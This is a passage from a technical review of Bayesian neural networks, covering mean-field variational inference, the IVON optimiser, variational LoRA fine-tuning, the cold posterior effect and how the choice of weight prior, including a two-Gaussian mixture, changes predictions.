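Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, an independent posterior can, in principle, match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue more broadly in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks don't need correlated posteriors. They prove that deep mean-field networks can give similar distributions over functions to shallower networks with more complex posteriors, and support this with experiments on small and large networks.

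The dispute is over whether training finds these good posteriors. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks were still often about ten times too confident between two clusters of data. Starting from a posterior with the right uncertainty didn't help, because training on the variational objective removed that uncertainty. They also note that Farquhar and colleagues judged the approximation by other criteria, such as accuracy on image classification. Both groups can be right, since a network may classify well without being uncertain in the right places.

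This uncertainty matters when it is used to choose which examples a network trains on. Foong and colleagues gave networks 50 extra training points from a data set about ship engines, always adding the point with the most uncertain prediction. The table gives the test error, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer: chosen points | One hidden layer: random points | Four hidden layers: chosen points | Four hidden layers: random points |
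|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field posterior | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The shallow mean-field network never picked points from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. Adding layers removed the harm but did not close the gap to the exact posterior.

### Changing the schedule or the strength of the KL term

Raising the weight of the KL term gradually, as Hinton and van Camp did to avoid their useless solution, gives units time to become useful before the full term applies, but it doesn't change the final objective. Trippe and Turner started from the true weights, and Foong and colleagues from a good posterior, and in both cases training under the full KL term moved away from the starting point. A gradual increase can therefore help only if the good solution is stable under the full KL term.

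Permanently scaling down the KL term changes the solution. With a KL weight of 0.1, the unit in the example needs to save only about 5 nats instead of 37. Coker and colleagues suggest that this may be why scaling improves variational networks in practice. But the objective then no longer measures a description length or bounds the evidence, and the weight distributions become narrower than the model implies.

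### IVON

A third approach keeps the objective and changes the optimiser. Bayes by Backprop applies ordinary gradient steps to each weight's mean and width. Natural-gradient methods instead measure the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, which leads to updates much like Adam's. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton).

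IVON keeps a mean $m$ and a curvature estimate $h$ for each weight. At each step it draws a weight $w$ from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and width $\sigma$, computes the slope $\hat g$ of the average loss there, and updates:

$$\hat h=\hat g\,\frac{w-m}{\sigma^2},\qquad h\leftarrow\beta_2h+(1-\beta_2)\hat h+\tfrac12(1-\beta_2)^2\frac{(h-\hat h)^2}{h+\delta}$$

$$m\leftarrow m-\alpha\,\frac{\bar g+\delta m}{h+\delta},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}$$

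Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\bar g$ is a running average of the slopes, and $\delta$ is the weight decay. In IVON, $\lambda$ is the effective number of training examples, usually set to the actual number, and raising it weakens the KL term. A weight with high curvature gets small steps and a narrow distribution.

The curvature estimate $\hat h$ needs no second derivatives, but it is very noisy. For the loss $\tfrac92(w-2)^2$, with $m=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a weight draw of 1.1 gives an estimate of -81 and a draw of 0.9 gives 99. Their average is 9, the true curvature. IVON therefore averages over many steps, with $\beta_2$ around 0.99999, and the last term in the update for $h$ keeps $h+\delta$ positive even when individual estimates are negative.

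IVON's prior is a single Gaussian centred at zero, with variance $1/(\lambda\delta)$. It enters the update only through $\delta$, as ordinary weight decay. In the ImageNet experiment, $\lambda$ is the number of images, 1,281,167, and $\delta=0.00005$, so the prior's standard deviation is 0.125. Bayes by Backprop could use any prior whose density it could compute, whereas IVON gets its simple form from the constant curvature of a Gaussian prior.

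The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.16 | 0.066 |
| Plain gradient descent with momentum | 76.63 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.30 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average over 64 sampled networks | 77.46 | 0.022 |

The gain of 0.8 points over plain gradient descent is the fairer measure, because AdamW is a weak baseline for this kind of network. On the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-20 classified 92.7 per cent correctly with IVON, 91.9 with plain gradient descent and 91.1 with Bayes by Backprop.

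Shen and colleagues also trained three GPT-2 language models from scratch on 49 billion tokens of web text. Replacing AdamW with IVON lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, from 18.1 to 17.9 with 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 with 355 million and from 13.0 to 12.6 with 773 million. Training the two smaller models took about a fifth longer with IVON.

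IVON minimises the usual mean-field objective when $\lambda$ is the number of examples, but it doesn't lose units. One likely reason is that training stops long before useless weights return to the prior. After the 200,000 steps of the CIFAR-10 runs, about 13 per cent of the starting value of $h$ remains. This leaves a weight that has no effect on the loss with a width of about 0.017, compared with 0.32 for the prior. Shen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they found that accuracy depends heavily on the starting value. Starting $h$ at 0.5 gave 92.7 per cent accuracy, while 0.001, which makes the initial widths 20 times larger, gave 9.9 per cent, no better than guessing.

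Later tests of IVON are less favourable. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested IVON on a task with 200 examples and a network of 83 weights. Even with the best of 160 settings, IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs, but its best run fit the training data better than the rival. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) found that IVON and Bayes by Backprop were the weakest of the methods it compared on three small image tasks, though it searched few settings for each method. Its CIFAR-10 test used a ResNet-18, whose standard design includes batch normalisation, a rescaling step that Shen and colleagues say works badly with IVON. This could explain part of the gap on CIFAR-10.

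### Fine-tuning language models

Most recent variational work on language models adapts a trained model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Training changes only $B$ and $A$, so variational methods have far fewer distributions to learn.

BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to LoRA, but gives distributions only to the matrix $A$. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), this requires 1.4 times as many trainable parameters as plain LoRA. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), Cong, Daheim and colleagues use IVON for both matrices, with a zero-mean Gaussian prior that has the same width for every weight. After training, they delete the 10 per cent of weights with the widest distributions. The table gives averages over six question-answering tasks for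 Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 0.187 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1 | 0.109 |
| BLoB, 10 sampled networks | 78.4 | 0.054 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8 | 0.133 |
| IVON, 10 sampled networks | 80.7 | 0.101 |

IVON was the more accurate and BLoB the better calibrated. Sampling cost BLoB 1.7 points of accuracy and IVON almost none.

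Abdennadher and Garner (2026) note in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* that the plain Gaussian prior remains the usual choice with IVON. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) also uses one. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead places a sparse Gaussian process prior on the two LoRA matrices and uses a more flexible posterior than independent Gaussians. Unlike the two-Gaussian mixture, which treats each weight separately, this prior links the weights.

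IVON's noise can also help during training. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, trained two language models with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The training method compares 16 attempts at each problem, and the model learns nothing from a problem if all of them succeed or all fail. Making four attempts with each of four sets of weights drawn from the IVON posterior gives more varied attempts. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 43.0 to 44.0 per cent for one model and from 45.4 to 46.9 for the other, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5. The prior again mirrors weight decay. Venkatkrishna and colleagues give a billion as a common value for $\lambda$, although the training set had only about 17,000 problems. At that value the KL term has almost no influence, and $\lambda$ mainly controls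 how much noise to add.

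## How much does the choice of prior change predictions?

In convolutional networks with posterior approximations that take little compute, changing the prior's family hardly changes the predictions. The choice of approximation and an adjustment called the posterior temperature both matter more. The prior makes a clearer difference in fully connected networks when researchers sample the posterior accurately. Most of this evidence comes from a dispute over why Bayesian neural networks often predict better with an altered posterior, and little of it concerns the two-Gaussian mixture directly.

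### The cold posterior effect

The posterior at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated around its peaks, and as $T$ approaches 0 only the MAP weights remain. In the one-weight example with $a=9$, a best value of 2 and a unit Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is 1.8 at both $T=1$ and $T=0.1$, but the width falls from 0.32 to 0.10.

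Tempering, a related adjustment, raises only the likelihood to the power $1/T$, as scaling down the KL term does in variational training. It would move the mean in the example to 1.98. Aitchison (2020) notes in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that, with a Gaussian prior, the two adjustments differ only in the width of the prior.

With a two-Gaussian prior, cooling also changes which weights the posterior keeps. Under the worked example's mixture, at $T=1$ the posterior favours the broad Gaussian for a weight whose best value exceeds 0.53, and at $T=0.1$ the threshold rises to 1.17. This happens because cooling makes the choice depend less on the areas under the posterior's two peaks and more on their heights, as in MAP training.

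Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew attention to how much cooling the posterior improves predictions, which they called the cold posterior effect. They sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under a unit Gaussian prior and averaged the predictions. At $T=1$ the average did worse than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Below $T=0.1$ it did much better, and it still beat the single network at $T=0.0001$. On IMDB, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

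They also found that earlier papers had used temperatures from 1/5 to below 1/1,000, or KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001, often without drawing attention to it. Two of the papers had lowered the temperature by accident.

If the prior and the likelihood are right and the calculation is exact, $T=1$ should give the best predictions on average. The effect therefore suggests a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the approximation to the posterior.

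### Inexact inference

Wenzel and colleagues doubted that their sampler was at fault. On small networks with data generated from the prior, it agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slower method Neal had used, and both did best at $T=1$. On the real data, the effect remained when they increased the batch size from 32 to 256.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of practical size, using 512 specialised processors. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data. They used $T=1$ and did not augment the training data with randomly shifted or flipped images. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on the normal test set and on a version with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

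| Method | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Average of 50 separately trained networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field approximation | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| Single network, gradient descent | 83.4 | 71.0 |

On normal images, the most accurate sampling gave the best predictions without any cooling. It did badly on corrupted images, where cooling helped.

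Izmailov and colleagues also found that $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood on IMDB, using the same network that had needed $T<1$ in the 2020 experiments. Data augmentation can't explain the disagreement, because neither group used it on the reviews. The groups used different samplers and different prior variances (1 and 1/40). Performance in the 2021 paper changed fairly little with the prior variance, so the sampler is perhaps the more likely cause.

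Cooling helps mean-field approximations by reducing their excess variance along directions in which the data vary. Odgers and colleagues study linear regression with the correct prior and likelihood, so any error comes from the approximation. Cooling leaves the means of the mean-field posterior unchanged and multiplies its variances by $T$. In the earlier illustration, the data vary along a single direction, with an assumed prior variance of 1 and an assumed exact posterior variance of 0.01 along it. With two weights, the mean-field variance along that direction is 0.02, and a temperature of about 0.5 corrects it. With 1,024 weights, the variance is 0.91, and a temperature of about 0.011 corrects it.

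But the same cooling makes the variance far too small away from the data. In every other direction the exact variance is still 1, because the data don't constrain it. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field posterior gives a variance of 0.91 there at $T=1$, which is nearly right, and 0.01 after cooling. On real regression problems with 500 fixed non-linear features, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 best matched the exact predictions on ordinary test data. Data unlike the training set needed higher temperatures, often above 1, so no single temperature can correct a mean-field posterior everywhere.

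### Augmented images and curated labels

Data augmentation may make the posterior too wide if a network trains on many altered copies of an image but the likelihood counts the image only once. Izmailov and colleagues reran the 2020 code with augmentation turned off and no longer saw the cold posterior effect. According to Cheng and colleagues, however, Nabarro and colleagues showed in 2022 that the effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. Cheng and colleagues also list a 2022 paper by Kapoor and colleagues among those that attribute the effect to the likelihood.

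Aitchison blames the way people build image data sets. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet include only images whose labels are clear. Suppose $S$ people label each image and the data set keeps it only if they all agree. If the model gives each person a probability $p$ of choosing "cat", they all choose it with probability $p^S$. The correct likelihood for a kept image is therefore the usual one raised to the power $S$, which is the same as tempering with $T=1/S$.

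Three experiments support this account:

- Galaxy Zoo 2 is a set of galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Aitchison compared 12,500 random galaxies with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and log likelihood by a factor of about 3 on the curated set and by only about 20 per cent on the random one.
- CIFAR-10H provides about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Networks trained on these images with a single label each showed a very large benefit from tempering. With all 50 labels, the benefit was far smaller.
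- Adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels removed the effect and eventually reversed it.

The CIFAR-10H result is less surprising than it looks, because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much as tempering does. Aitchison accepts this and replies that a Bayesian should use all the labels.

Aitchison also found a strong effect in MAP training and took this as support for the same account. But tempering a MAP objective with a Gaussian prior is equivalent to widening the prior, so this test can't distinguish a wrong likelihood from a prior that is too narrow.

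Curation, too, seems to explain only part of the cold posterior effect, according to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), which adds that the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to identify. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own. Each explanation can therefore be right for some experiments.

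### A poor Gaussian prior

Wenzel and colleagues tried Gaussian priors with a range of variances on CIFAR-10, and cooling the posterior helped with all of them. This suggests that a poorly chosen prior width doesn't by itself explain why cooling helps.

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, questioned the shape of the prior. They trained networks by gradient descent without any prior and looked at the resulting weights. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them fairly well. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the weights had heavy tails in the early layers and were close to Gaussian in the later ones. Neighbouring weights within the same convolutional filter were strongly correlated.

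They then built these features into priors and sampled the posteriors, with five runs per setting and 300 sampled networks per run, of which they discarded the first 50. The results depended on the kind of network:

- In fully connected networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), Laplace and Student's t priors gave lower test error than a Gaussian at $T=1$. They also removed the cold posterior effect or reversed it. Calibration got worse on MNIST and better on FashionMNIST.
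- In convolutional networks on the same data, all the priors did about equally well at $T=1$. Cooling helped under the Gaussian priors and hurt under the heavy-tailed ones.
- In ResNets on CIFAR-10, a Gaussian prior with correlations inside each filter did best, but it slightly increased the benefit from cooling.

A better prior can therefore remove the cold posterior effect in one kind of network and strengthen it in another. In the ResNets, turning off data augmentation almost eliminated the effect, which agrees with the results from near-exact sampling. On small regression problems, $T=1$ was best throughout and no prior was consistently better than the others, although the samplers had not converged well.

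When Fortuin and colleagues replaced sampling with a mean-field approximation on CIFAR-10, all the priors performed about equally, and much worse than with sampling. They suspect the mean-field approximation is too crude for the prior to matter.

### Four priors and seven ways to approximate the posterior

Cheng and colleagues tested this suspicion more widely in 2026, using convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without augmentation. They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student's t priors with fixed widths, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$.

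Their seven methods were of three types. Bayes by Backprop and IVON fit mean-field posteriors. The linearised Laplace approximation uses MacKay's Gaussian around the MAP weights and treats the network as linear in its weights near them. It could use only some of the priors because the software couldn't compute the curvature for all of them. The other four are particle methods, which train several networks at once and push them apart, either in their weights or in their predictions.

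For each combination of method, data set, prior and temperature, they tried 8 to 18 training settings and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They ran that setting with three random seeds and measured accuracy, likelihood, calibration error and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

For a given method and data set, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped at every temperature. The likelihood and calibration curves sometimes differed between priors, for example on FashionMNIST with one of the particle methods, but much less than they differed between methods.

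The choice of inference method mattered far more than the choice of prior. Bayes by Backprop and IVON improved markedly with cooling but were the least accurate even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had good likelihoods but poor calibration. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training. Their results changed little with temperature, especially when the force between networks acted on the weights. This is probably because the networks end up near peaks of the posterior, and cooling doesn't move the peaks.

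Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and finally trying different simple priors. They stress that this doesn't make priors unimportant, because they tested only four simple families at fixed widths. They also searched few settings, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

The 2026 study tested only convolutional networks, and Fortuin and colleagues had found that priors hardly differ at $T=1$ in small convolutional networks even with careful sampling. Its result therefore doesn't show that approximate inference hides the prior's effect. Heavy-tailed priors had helped in fully connected networks, which the study didn't include.

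### What this implies for the two-Gaussian mixture

None of the four priors in the 2026 study was a mixture of two Gaussians, and all four pull small weights towards zero much less strongly than the mixture in the worked example does. The table gives the pull when each prior has a scale of 1, which may not be the scale used in the experiments. The Student's t prior has three degrees of freedom.

| Prior | Pull on a weight of 0.005 | Pull on a weight of 2 |
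|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.005 | 2 |
| Student's t | 0.007 | 1.1 |
| Cauchy | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 |
| Two-Gaussian mixture | 799 | 2 |

Similar results under the first four priors are therefore weak evidence about the mixture. Fixing the widths weakens the evidence further, because the mixture's main effect comes from the ratio between its two widths.

Izmailov and colleagues did test a two-Gaussian prior with near-exact sampling, on IMDB. They used 80 sampled networks for each prior.

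| Prior | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Log likelihood per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1/40 | 86.6 | 0.029 | -0.311 |
| Two Gaussians, variances 1/40 and 1/160 | 86.3 | 0.025 | -0.317 |
| Logistic, variance 1/40 | 86.9 | 0.024 | -0.304 |

The differences are small, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points with the 25,000 test reviews used in the 2020 experiment. But this mixture was very mild, with a broad Gaussian only twice as wide as its narrow one, compared with 403 times as wide in the worked example. With equal proportions, the penalty for leaving zero would be 1.1 nats instead of 6. The mixture was also narrower overall than the other two priors.

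The largest reported advantage for the mixture is still from MNIST in 2015, when it cut the error of a 1,200-unit network from 2.04 to 1.32 per cent. The failed replications and the 2026 results both make such a large gap look less typical. But the 2026 results don't test it directly, because the 2015 network was fully connected and had a much more extreme prior.

The finding about heavy tails offers some indirect support for the mixture. Kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is the average fourth power of a variable divided by the square of its average square. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 6 for both a Laplace distribution and the worked example's mixture. The mixture only partly resembles a Laplace distribution, because the mixture's density falls off like a Gaussian's for very large weights.

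Arnstad and colleagues say their Dirichlet scale mixtures fit recent findings that heavy-tailed priors can weaken the cold posterior effect. That claim relies on earlier work, and the evidence from Fortuin and colleagues supports it only for fully connected networks. Arnstad and colleagues also report that the advantages of their priors are clearest when the inputs are correlated and the data set is fairly small. One would expect any prior to matter most on a small data set.

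### From weights to functions

A weight prior is hard to judge because people have beliefs about what a network should compute, but seldom about its weights. Different weights can also compute the same function. For example, a ReLU hidden unit might have one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing these to 10 and 0.1 leaves the unit's contribution to the next layer unchanged, but raises the penalty under a unit Gaussian prior from 1 nat to about 50.

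To see what a unit Gaussian prior implies for predictions, Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for a ResNet-20 from it and ran the resulting networks on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each random network put most of its probability on a few classes, which were the same for every image. Averaged over 100 random networks, the predictions were close to uniform across classes. A prior that favours no class on average can therefore still favour networks that largely ignore their input.

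Depth makes it even harder to tell how a prior on the weights will affect predictions. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) notes that Gaussian weights give outputs with heavier tails as layers are added. In the extreme case of one unit per layer and no non-linear functions, the output is the input times a product of Gaussian weights. Its kurtosis is 3 with one layer, 9 with two and 27 with three.

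Network width has the opposite effect and can hide the difference between a mixture and a single Gaussian. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of about 1, each multiplied by a weight drawn from the worked example's mixture. The total has a standard deviation of 22 and a kurtosis of 3.003, almost exactly what a single Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.71 would give. In a very wide network, the two priors therefore imply nearly the same distribution over functions, although only the mixture makes half of the weights almost zero.

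If the network is wide enough, exact averaging over the posterior should then give similar predictions under both priors. Predictions from MAP training and mean-field approximations can still differ, because their penalties apply to each weight separately. Some of the mixture's effect on accuracy may therefore come from how it interacts with the approximation rather than from a better prior belief about the function.

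Izmailov and colleagues argue that the architecture influences which functions are plausible more than the weight prior does. In their experiments, changing the family or width of the prior had a minor effect.

Other researchers specify beliefs about functions directly. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* adjusts the weight prior until the functions it produces resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process, whose smoothness and typical size are easier to interpret. Arnstad and colleagues also describe a prior by Nalisnick and colleagues that penalises a network for predicting very differently from a simpler one.
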